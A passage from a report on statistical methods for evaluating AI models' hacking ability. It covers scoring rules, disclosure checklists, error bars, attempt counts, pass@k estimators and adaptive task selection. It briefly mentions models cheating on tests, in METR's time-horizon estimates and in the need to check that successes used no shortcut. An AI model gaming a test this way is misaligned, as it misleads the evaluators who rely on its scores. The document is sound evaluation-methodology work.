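- a correct solution that works differently from the reference
- an incomplete solution
- a solution to a related but different problem
- an attempt that does nothing

The first should pass and the other three should fail. Ding and Wu similarly recommend testing repaired CyberGym tasks with both the reference input and inputs that trigger other flaws.

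Publishing a test's reference solution helps others check the test, but future models could also learn the answer from it. The test's builder can reduce this risk by sharing solutions only with other testing teams. The builder can also publish a log showing when each solution last passed, though this is weaker evidence because nobody else can run the solutions.

### One set of attempts, several scores

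Two teams with identical records can report different results if they define success differently. CyberGym's official rule is one of several ways to score the files from the GLM-5.3 sweep.

| What counts as a success | Successes out of 1,507 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The file crashes the vulnerable version | 1,435 | 95.2% |
| It crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one | 1,286 | 85.3% |
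| It triggers the intended flaw, whatever happens in the fixed version | 1,207 | 80.1% |
| It triggers the intended flaw and doesn't crash the fixed version | 1,187 | 78.8% |

The model could test any number of files on the vulnerable version, but only its final choice counted. A team that accepted any successful file from the attempt would get the same score or a higher one.

The choice of rule matters even more when models cheat. METR, a research organisation, estimates time horizons as AISI does, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Another team could rerun the test exactly and still publish a very different number if it didn't know which rule METR had used.

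### What a report should disclose

Some of this information is missing even from papers that compare systems directly. Rice and colleagues checked five published CAGE 4 comparisons for four details: which version of the defender the researchers ran, how they sampled its results, what they scored, and which attacker the defender faced. None included all four. One paper compared an agent that used seven defenders with others that used the standard five.

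Even the "±" after a score can be misleading, because papers calculate it differently. One paper reports a spread of 1.42 points across the averages of three long runs for a retrained version of KEEP. Another reports a spread of 84 across 100 episodes for the original. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which version is more consistent.

Rice and colleagues propose a disclosure checklist for CAGE 4, and much of it applies to other interactive tests. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader checklist. It separates task validity (whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test) from outcome validity (whether the checker scores the result correctly). According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found that faults in set-up or scoring can change measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

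Together with the faults found in CyberGym and CAGE 4, these checklists suggest the following minimum for an interactive test:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs, or a checksum if the model is a downloadable file
- the version of the test, any tasks left out, and the opponent if there is one
- the harness version, the full prompt and the available tools
- container images or exact package versions
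- limits on tokens, turns, time, memory and network access
- the number of attempts, the sampling settings, any random seeds, and what each error bar measures
- the rule for success, and how it treats refusals, cheating, interrupted attempts and retries
- how the builders tested the checker, and any errors they know of
- logs that separate the commands a model sent from the actions that the environment carried out

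A question set needs a shorter version of this list, with the parser in place of the environment and the checker.

Ding and Wu's account of their GLM-5.3 sweep shows that most of these details take little space to report. They name the provider's official service and the exact version of the harness, Claude Code, and print the full prompt. The model had one attempt at each task, with four hours, 10 GB of memory, no web search, and no limit on tokens or turns. They repeated attempts that failed because of the model service or the evaluation server, but kept the model's own failures in the results. It would also be useful to know how quickly the service replied, since the main limit was on time.

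## How many tasks and attempts a stable estimate needs

A second team can copy every setting on that list and still get a different score, because the model behaves differently from one attempt to the next. If the team uses new tasks of the same kind, the score will probably differ more. The size of the difference depends on how many tasks there are, how many attempts the model makes at each, and how much its success probability varies between tasks.

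### The variance of an average score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that its builders could have used. Suppose the test has n tasks and the model makes K attempts at each. On a task with success probability p, the share of attempts that succeed varies around p with variance p × (1 − p)/K. The value of p also varies, because some tasks are harder than others. Luck during an attempt has nothing to do with which tasks the builders chose, so the two variances add up. Averaging over n independent tasks divides the total by n:

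variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance of p between tasks and W is the average of p × (1 − p), the same two quantities used to calculate the intraclass correlation. The standard error is the square root of the result. With many tasks, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

On a 40-task test, a model might never solve 16 tasks, solve 12 half the time and always solve the other 12. Its expected score is then (12 × 0.5 + 12 × 1)/40 = 45%. W is 12 × 0.25/40 = 0.075. B is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, or 0.375 − 0.2025 = 0.1725. With one attempt per task, the standard error is √((W + B)/40) = √(0.2475/40), or 7.9 points.

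If the claim concerns only these 40 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, so B drops out of the formula.

| Claim | One attempt per task | Ten attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model does on tasks like these | 7.9 points | 6.7 points | 6.6 points |
| How the model does on these 40 tasks | 4.3 points | 1.4 points | 0 |

The example is invented, but its intraclass correlation (0.70) and standard deviation per sweep (4.3 points) are close to the figures for *Patch-to-PoC* and *MobileCybench*.

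If a model scores 80% on 2,000 questions with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000), or 0.9 points. The interactive test would need about 3,100 tasks, also attempted once each, to match that. At $10 an attempt, roughly AISI's average, one run through them would cost $31,000, and somebody would first have to build more than 3,000 new environments. Repeating the original 40 tasks could not give the same precision for a claim about similar tasks, because the error never falls below 6.6 points, however many repeats are run.

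### These tasks or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. A company checking whether an update has made its model worse at Cybench needs only benchmark accuracy. Anyone who cites a Cybench score as evidence of hacking ability is making a claim about generalized accuracy and needs the wider error bar that goes with it.

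Even the wider error bar assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Cybench uses 40 tasks chosen from four competitions, which were not a random sample of all possible hacking problems. The formula can't account for a selection that favours, say, cryptography over network attacks.

With ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, the correct standard error is 6.7 points for a claim about similar tasks and 1.4 points for a claim about these 40. A common mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task, which gives √(0.45 × 0.55/400), or 2.5 points, in both cases. Miller warns against pooling attempts like this. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although they separate the two variances correctly elsewhere in their paper.

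### More tasks or more attempts

The pooled figure of 2.5 points would be correct for 400 different tasks with one attempt at each. The same 400 attempts therefore give a much more precise estimate of generalized accuracy when spread over more tasks. If T is the total number of attempts, the variance is B/n + W/T. For a fixed T, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that testers should use every available task before repeating any.

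This advice works for question sets and for tests with unused tasks. Once the tasks run out, the tester has to weigh the cost of building a new task against the cost of repeating an old one. If a new task costs b to build and an attempt costs c, making about √((W/B) × (b/c)) attempts at each task gives the lowest variance for a given budget. In the 40-task example, with attempts at $10 each, that means about seven attempts per task if each new environment costs $1,000, but only one if an automated system can build an environment for $6.

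The benefit of repeating tasks depends on W. Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per task reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In the 40-task example the limit is 30%, because the model either always or never solves most of the tasks.

Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. In Miller's example, it reduces W to zero but triples B from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single sweep stays the same, and repeating the sweep no longer reduces it.

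### Sweeps needed to compare two models

To compare two models on a fixed set of tasks, the tester runs several sweeps with each and compares the averages. If one sweep has standard deviation σ and each model gets s sweeps, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/s). By the usual 5% standard, an observed difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of δ will pass that threshold 80% of the time if it is another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for s gives

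sweeps per model = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation in their software tests (1.5 points), each agent needs 9 sweeps to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. With 500 tasks per sweep, 36 sweeps come to 18,000 attempts per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 sweeps at the smallest standard deviation they observed and 51 at the largest. Raising the chance of detecting a 2-point difference from 80% to 95% increases the requirement from 9 sweeps to 15.

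In the 40-task example, σ is 4.3 points, so detecting a 5-point difference (two tasks out of 40) takes 12 sweeps, or 480 attempts per model. With the usual three sweeps, a tester can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

When the formula gives only one or two sweeps, that number is too low, because the formula assumes a known σ. Bjarnason and colleagues list two sweeps per agent as enough to detect a 5-point difference at σ = 1.5. If the tester has to estimate σ from those same four sweeps, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30, and the chance of detecting the difference falls from 91% to about 45%. A single sweep of each model gives no estimate of σ. The tester can use a σ measured earlier on a similar model, but σ changes as models improve.

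### Two models on the same tasks

When both models attempt the same tasks, the tester can subtract their results task by task. Hard tasks tend to lower both scores together, so the differences vary less than the scores do. This matters for claims about similar tasks. Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂) / δ²

D is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and the subscripts refer to the models. D is small if the same tasks are hard for both models. If a claim covers only the tasks in the test, D drops out, as B did before, and pairing has no further advantage.

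Miller uses the formula to argue that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, but the calculation appears to contain an arithmetic error. It assumes that both models' success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller gives D as 1/9, which leads to 969 questions for a 3-point difference with no luck within questions. Under those assumptions, D is actually 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which leads to about 730 questions. The recommendation is still reasonable because luck within questions raises the number needed.

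The table shows the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. It uses the corrected value of D and Miller's W of 1/6 for each model.

| Tasks | One attempt each | Ten attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 points | 15 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |

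Many reported gaps between models on 40-task tests are smaller than 13 points. These gaps may be real on those tasks, but they are weak evidence of how the models would compare on other tasks.

With one attempt per task, the simplest paired method is McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It excludes tasks that both models solved or both failed, and tests whether the remaining tasks split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 solved seven more tasks in Codex than in Terminus-2. If Codex solved 7 tasks that Terminus-2 missed and missed none that Terminus-2 solved, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.6% of the time. If the split was 12 to 5, they would do so 14% of the time. Both cases give the same scores, so readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap is more than luck. Publishing the result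 for each task would let them check at no extra cost.

### Tasks that share an environment

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. This assumption fails when several items use the same material, because a model that misunderstands the material may fail them all. Miller measured the effect on reading tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the full set gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

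Security tests have the same structure. The 110 vulnerabilities in the web part of AgentCyberRange would count as 110 independent items if a model's results within an application were unrelated, but as only about 15, one per application, if those results always matched. With a correlation of 0.2 within each application, they would count as about 48. Multiple-choice questions written from the same textbook chapter may also be related, but a set of several thousand is still large even if its effective size is halved.

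The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. Cybench's four competitions, for example, are too few to show how much results vary between competitions.

### Counts out of ten

The largest simulated attacks have so few attempts that the normal approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, no longer works. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt at a task. The probability that it fails all ten of ten attempts is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The estimate and its calculated standard error are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time therefore misses it about 60% of the time.

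The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every success probability under which the observed count would not be surprising, given the spread which that probability implies. The table shows both methods applied to The Last Ones. AISI reported the first result in April 2026 and the next two in May. The last row is hypothetical.

| Model | Completed attempts | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
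|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% |
| A model that never finishes | 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–28% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished this attack twice as often as the first, but chance could easily produce that gap, so the result does not establish that the newer version is better at it. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 30% and 60%.

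On AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, the newer version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts and the first version never did. If the first version also had ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 21% of the time, and gaps as large as those on the two networks combined about 7% of the time. The newer version is therefore probably better, though the evidence comes from only two networks.

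Equal success counts don't show equal ability either. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, reports that some Mythos sceptics cite GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of cyber tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished in 3 of 10 attempts, but their true success rates could still be 15% and 55%.

AISI's charts of progress through The Last Ones shade the area between the best and worst attempts. This range usually widens with more attempts, unlike a confidence interval, which narrows. Some models in the April chart had 10 attempts at the full budget and others had 5, so the widths of their shaded areas aren't comparable.

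For its time horizons, AISI uses a better method, the hierarchical bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, then draws attempts at random from each chosen task and recalculates the result. The spread over 1,000 repetitions reflects both the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts. The estimate still depends on the tasks available, and only six last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If these six are a random sample of long tasks, a model that reliably solves only 61% of long tasks would still have a 5% chance of drawing six it can solve, so 61% is the lower limit at 95% confidence. With five attempts per task, treating all 30 successes as independent would raise that limit to 90%, which is far too confident.

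### When no attempt succeeds

If a model has success probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success probability that n failures leave plausible:

highest plausible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures in ten attempts, the success probability could still be as high as 26%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is 28% because it allows for error in both directions. AISI averaged five attempts at its capture-the-flag tasks for recent models, and after five failures at one task, the success probability could plausibly be as high as 45%.

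The same equation gives the number of attempts a tester must plan for to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Success probability per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

At 95% confidence, 59 failures in a row rule out a success probability above 5%, and 299 rule out one above 1%. No number of failures can show that the probability is zero. These bounds apply only to the harness and budget used.

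Failures on different tasks can't be added up to reach the 59 failures needed for any one task. If a model fails once at each of 59 tasks, its average success probability on tasks of that kind is probably below 5%, but it could still have a good chance of solving one of the 59.

### Estimating pass@k

Estimating pass@k by estimating p from the attempts and calculating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average. For a task with p = 0.2, the true pass@5 is 67%, but estimating p from ten attempts and using this formula gives 59% on average. Random errors in p don't cancel because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

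Averaging over every possible group of k attempts, as Bjarnason and colleagues did for pass@5, avoids this bias. With m attempts, of which c succeeded, the estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b > a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Each group has a (1 − p)^k chance of containing only failures, so the fraction is an unbiased estimate of that chance. The corresponding estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k).

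An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When m equals k, there is only one group of k attempts, so each task scores either 0 or 1. Running more attempts gives more groups to average over. The estimator needs at least k attempts per task, so a tester with three can't estimate pass@10 without assuming something about how success probabilities vary.

### Hierarchical models

Some testers make that kind of assumption explicit with a hierarchical model, which estimates the success probabilities of all the tasks together. In the 40-task example, suppose the tested model fails both attempts at a task. From those attempts alone, the estimated success probability would be 0%. But 12 of the 40 tasks have a success probability of one half, and the model will fail both attempts on an average of 3 of them, as well as on the 16 tasks it never solves. A task with two failures therefore has a 3 in 19 chance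 of being one of the 12, and the best estimate of its success probability is about 8%. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate for each task combines its own results with those from other tasks.

Nobody knows the distribution of success probabilities in advance, so the method estimates it from the same data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for this. The software models the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of effects for the AI model, the subject area, the task and anything else the tester wants to include. It gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for tests with fewer than 20 data points. Their rule of thumb is that conventional statistical tests need at least 20 to 30 data points in each group.

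NIST researchers tested a related method on 22 language models and three question sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It can also separate B from W. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but results on individual questions were more consistent from attempt to attempt in one task than in the other.

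These narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. Many such models assume that the log-odds of success follow a bell curve across tasks. In the 40-task example, a bell curve would fit badly because 28 tasks have a success probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes their log-odds infinite. NIST's researchers note that there are some ways to check the method's assumptions, but a check based on 40 tasks can miss a poor fit.

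The evidence that hierarchical models improve results on agent tests is mixed. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found the hierarchical one most stable when data were scarce. As the amount of data varied, its estimates of how much reasoning helped changed a quarter as much as those from a bootstrap that also allowed for groups. But stable estimates can still be inaccurate, since pulling every estimate towards the average would make results more stable even if the average were wrong. *HSPR* (2026), a method for estimating agents' scores on software tests, measured the error directly. Removing the hierarchical part raised the average error from 1.66 to 1.81 points, with a 95% interval for the increase of −0.01 to 0.30, so any benefit was small and might have been zero.

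*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses mostly conventional methods, although one of the intervals it recommends supports the case for Bayesian ones. It argues that reporting no uncertainty is a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics. This seems right for cyber tests, where a simple Wilson interval around 3 successes in 10 attempts would prevent more mistakes than a refined model of the same attempts.

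### Attempts needed for different claims

Ranking models is the most demanding use of a test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) suggests declaring one model better only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, and adding attempts until the intervals are narrow enough. This rule is safe but strict, so testers who follow it will miss some real differences. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, a direct comparison would put the chance of so large a gap between equally good models at about 0.6%, well below the usual 5% threshold.

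A leaderboard of ten models also involves 45 pairwise comparisons, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by 45, which roughly doubles the number of sweeps needed. In the 40-task example, each model would need 26 sweeps instead of 12 to detect a 5-point difference.

Adding attempts doesn't help if the ranking changes from one environment to another. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small Stanford student project by Ho, ran four models once each on a website and a simulated water-treatment plant. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known weaknesses and Claude Haiku found 7. At the plant, Codex Mini found 2 of 10 and Haiku found 8. With only one attempt per model in each environment, nobody can tell how much of this reversal was luck. If it is real, a reliable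 overall ranking would require more environments.

Estimating a rate usually takes fewer attempts than ranking models, unless the rate has to be compared with a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% safety threshold, where it would make little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. If a model solves 10 of 40 tasks in one sweep, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 14% to 40%, which is too wide to tell whether its true rate is above or below the threshold.

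A single success can show that a capability exists, provided someone checks that the model solved the intended problem without a shortcut. The number of attempts in the table is then only how many the tester should plan for. The figures for differences and averages use the worked examples above, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

| Claim | What it takes |
|---|---|
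| One model scores 5 points higher than another on the same 40 tasks | 12 sweeps, or 480 attempts, per model |
| One model scores 5 points higher than another on tasks like these | about 1,300 tasks, with one attempt per model at each |
| A model's success rate on one task, to within 10 points | about 100 attempts |
| A model's average on tasks like these, to within 5 points | about 380 tasks, with one attempt at each |
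| A model can do a task at all | one checked success; 59 attempts if it succeeds 5% of the time |
| A model succeeds at a task less than 5% of the time | 59 failures and no successes |
| A model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time | 299 failures and no successes |

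## Getting more information from each attempt

In the 40-task example, showing that one model beats another by 5 points took 480 attempts per model, or $4,800 at $10 an attempt. Testers can reduce this cost by recording more than pass or fail, running fewer tasks, or moving attempts to where they are most useful. These savings all depend on assumptions about how models behave, which may not hold for a new model.

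### Credit for partial progress

DeepRed, the test presented in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, uses public write-ups to divide each of its ten challenges into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or getting a first login. No model captured a final flag in preliminary tests, so pass/fail scoring would have given almost no information. With checkpoints, the ten models' average scores ranged from 5% to 35%.

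The paper reports a cost of about $70 for one set of runs with all ten models. That seems too low, because the tokens it reports would cost about $1,300 at the listed input prices, or $130 with a 90% discount for caching.

Reading one record took a person up to an hour even after practice, so DeepRed uses one language model to summarise the record and another to judge which checkpoints the attempt reached. The best of twelve pairings agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.72, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human raters agreed with one another at 0.78. The 0.72 is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best pairing using the same records. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, every judging model agreed with people less often than expected by chance.

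Lee and Brumley avoid this problem in ExploitBench, their test on V8 flaws, by having programs check all 16 of its flags. The flags form five stages, from reaching the flawed code to running the attacker's own code. Most checks use random values that change each time, and an exploit earns credit only if it works in all three rounds, so an unreliable exploit may earn nothing.

The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each of the last four stages in at least one of three attempts. It covers the study's main setup, in which every model used the same harness.

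| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside V8's protective barrier | Got past the barrier | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight publicly available models in the study scored 0 on the last stage in the main setup, so a pass/fail test would not have shown the large difference between GPT-5.5 and Haiku. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's Codex harness. Different stages also rank the models differently. In the main setup, Gemini gained control inside the barrier on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 was the only public model to get past the barrier.

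Stage scores are most useful when full success is rare. Suppose a task has four stages in a fixed order, and two models differ by the same amount at every stage. The last two columns show how many attempts each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Chance of passing each stage | Chance of full success | Attempts with pass/fail scores | Attempts with stage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
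| 30% and 40% | 0.8% and 2.6% | about 840 | about 240 |
| 60% and 70% | 13% and 24% | about 190 | about 160 |
| 90% and 95% | 66% and 81% | about 120 | about 140 |

In the first row, nearly every attempt fails, so pass/fail scores vary less between attempts than stage scores do. Stage scores still need fewer attempts because they widen the gap between the models from less than 2 points to almost 6. In the last row, stage scores reduce the variance by nearly half, but they also shrink the gap from 16 points to 11, which cancels the benefit.

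The calculation assumes that the better model is better at every stage. If it is better only at the early stages, its stage score rises while its chance of success stays at zero. DeepRed gives every checkpoint the same weight, so finding a service counts as much as gaining administrator access. The DeepRed paper reports that some models got an ordinary user account and then searched for the flag without trying to gain the access they needed.

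### Whether the attempt reached the skill being tested

A failed attempt is poor evidence about a skill if the model never got the chance to use it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find a value early in a task, carry out a series of other steps, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 6 of 15 attempts, and 5 of those 6 succeeded. The other nine attempts failed, but they aren't evidence of poor memory because the model never had the value to remember.

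The success rate among attempts that reached the relevant point measures the skill better, but it uses fewer attempts. For 5 successes in 6 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 97%. Starting every attempt with the value already found would give more data about memory, but would no longer test the whole task.

In the records, Flash appeared to be trying the wrong kind of connection. To test this, Shao and colleagues ran 92 versions of the task with a hint about which connection to use, and the same 92 with an unhelpful message of the same length. They then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

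| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the value, no hint | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the value, with hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished the task, no hint | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished the task, with hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished after finding the value, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

When the models had no hint, a tester who gave credit for finding the value would rank the newer model far ahead, although it finished the task less often. Finding the value was a good substitute for the final result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always succeeded once it had the value, but a poor one with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The experiment doesn't show why the newer model failed after finding the value. One possibility is the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which the researchers had set for the earlier study.

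Checkpoints can also show when attempts provide no information about the question being tested. Another of the tasks was meant to compare how models react when a retry succeeds and when it stays ambiguous. None of the 20 attempts got that far, because the models that reached the first ambiguous result generally switched to another approach. More attempts at the same task would probably have been uninformative too.

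### Choosing informative tasks

Another way to save money is to leave out tasks whose results are easy to predict. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The information that one attempt gives about θ is a² × p × (1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination and p is the chance of success. If two tasks have equal discrimination, one attempt with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as 25 attempts with a 99% chance.

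*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a simple rule of keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved. Across general agent tests, none of them about security, the rule removed 44–70% of tasks and largely preserved the rankings. When agents used an unfamiliar harness, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The wrongly ordered pairs probably mostly had close scores, and close comparisons are often the ones that matter. Predictions of the scores themselves got much worse, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but 65% with an unfamiliar harness. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one test had only 4 among its 65.

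Filtering tasks by older models' results can remove the ones that are most informative about newer models. If a = 1, a model whose ability is 3 units higher will solve 95% of the time a task that older models solve 50% of the time, and the task gives less than a fifth as much information about it. The newer model would solve 50% of the time a task that older models solved only 5% of the time, but the filter would already have removed that task. ExploitBench is an extreme case, because no public model in the main setup ran its own code on any of the 41 flaws. A filter based on those results would have removed all 41, including the 18 on which Mythos Preview succeeded.

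A program can instead pick the most informative next task after each result. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) tests this with 20 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using results from 65 systems. The table shows the average error in predicting a system's full score.

| How the 20 tasks were chosen | Plain success rate | Corrected with item response theory |
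|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 points | 5.2 points |
| For information | 13.2 points | 3.9 points |

When tasks are chosen to be informative, the plain success rate is misleading because the program gives strong systems harder tasks and weak systems easier ones, which pulls all their success rates towards 50%. The correction accounts for the difficulty of the tasks each system received. It would let a tester run only 20 of the 89 tasks and estimate the full-set score to within about 4 points on average, which is accurate enough for a rough check but not for distinguishing systems 2 points apart.

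Johnson and Helm also compared summaries of a new system's attempt records with summaries for earlier systems. This reduced the error from 13.7 to 12.2 points when the new system had attempted only one random task. With 20 informative tasks, this improved the corrected estimate by only 0.2 points.

Cyber testers may not have enough past results for these methods. In *cua-speedrun*, a simpler item response method used results from only eight earlier agents. Its predictions from 32 computer-use tasks were off by 8.1 points on average, compared with 5.1 for a random selection spread across difficulty levels. A private cyber test with results from ten models is closer to those eight agents than to Johnson and Helm's 65 systems.

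The penetration-testing protocol in *From Controlled to the Wild* also accounts for the cost of each target. It uses past results to choose the subset of targets that best tracks scores on the full set within a spending limit, which in the paper's example is 40% of the full cost. The paper reports no measured saving. It recommends running the subset often during development and the full set periodically, and rechecking the selection as agents change.

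### Adding up several runs

The same protocol merges the findings of several runs and scores them as one campaign, which suits tests where a model looks for many flaws in one application. Its experiments used three applications with 108 known flaws and ran each combination of model and harness three times.

Merging the findings from several runs increases recall, the share of known flaws found, but can reduce precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Suppose three runs each report the same 20 real flaws and 5 different false ones. Each run has a precision of 80%, but the merged list has 20 real flaws and 15 false ones, so its precision is 57%.

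The effect of merging runs differed widely between two open-source harnesses, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Merging three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall while keeping it fairly precise. PentAGI accumulated so many false reports that, on two of the three applications, its combined score for precision and recall was lower after merging than in an average single run. Some apparently false reports may be real flaws missing from the list, so the protocol includes periodic expert review of unmatched findings.

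Three runs scored separately give some indication of the spread, but merging them produces only one score. A tester who wants an error bar for the merged score therefore needs several groups of three runs.

### Where more attempts help

Before paying for more attempts, a tester should find out where the variance comes from. Ho did this in a student project, for example, using a score for how safely four models behaved in two scenarios. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of the estimated variance and differences between scenarios for 2.8%. The other 22.2% came from interaction between model and scenario, meaning that some models did relatively better in one scenario than in the other.

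A test needs more scenarios if the interaction is large and more attempts if luck plays a large part. Ho ran each model only once in each scenario, so the 22.2% includes both the interaction and luck. A second attempt at each of the eight combinations would have allowed Ho to separate them, though two scenarios are still far too few for reliable percentages.

Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck most when they go to tasks with uncertain outcomes. For a fixed set of tasks, the ideal number of attempts at each is proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. In the 40-task example, all the luck comes from the 12 tasks that the model solves half the time. Ten attempts at each of those 12 would be as informative as ten at each of the 40, and would take 120 attempts instead of 400.

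The tester doesn't know in advance which 12 they are, but can make five attempts at every task, then five more at those with mixed results. This takes about 256 attempts and gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.7 if the same number were spread evenly. The benefit is small because an uncertain task has a 1 in 16 chance of giving five identical results, which leads the tester to wrongly treat it as settled.

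The method works better with more attempts. A tester who runs eight attempts per task, then 20 more on each task with mixed results, needs about 560 attempts to reach a standard error of 0.9 points. Spreading attempts evenly across tasks would take about 940.

This rule can also bias the score. If a task with a 10% success probability gets five attempts, and five more only when the first five have mixed results, the estimated success rate averages 7%. Five failures end the testing and leave the estimate at 0%, while mixed results lead to more attempts, which usually lower the estimate. Evaluators can remove the bias by using the first round only to decide how many new attempts each task gets and scoring only the new ones, but this discards the first round's data. A hierarchical model can use all the attempts if its assumptions about the tasks are sound.

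### Stopping at the first success

Stopping after a success saves attempts but distorts the success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the tester stops at the first success or after three failures. If the tester repeats this procedure many times and divides successes by attempts in each run, the resulting rates average about 67%.

| Result | Probability | Recorded success rate |
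|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 50% | 100% |
| Success on the second | 25% | 50% |
| Success on the third | 12.5% | 33% |
| Three failures | 12.5% | 0% |

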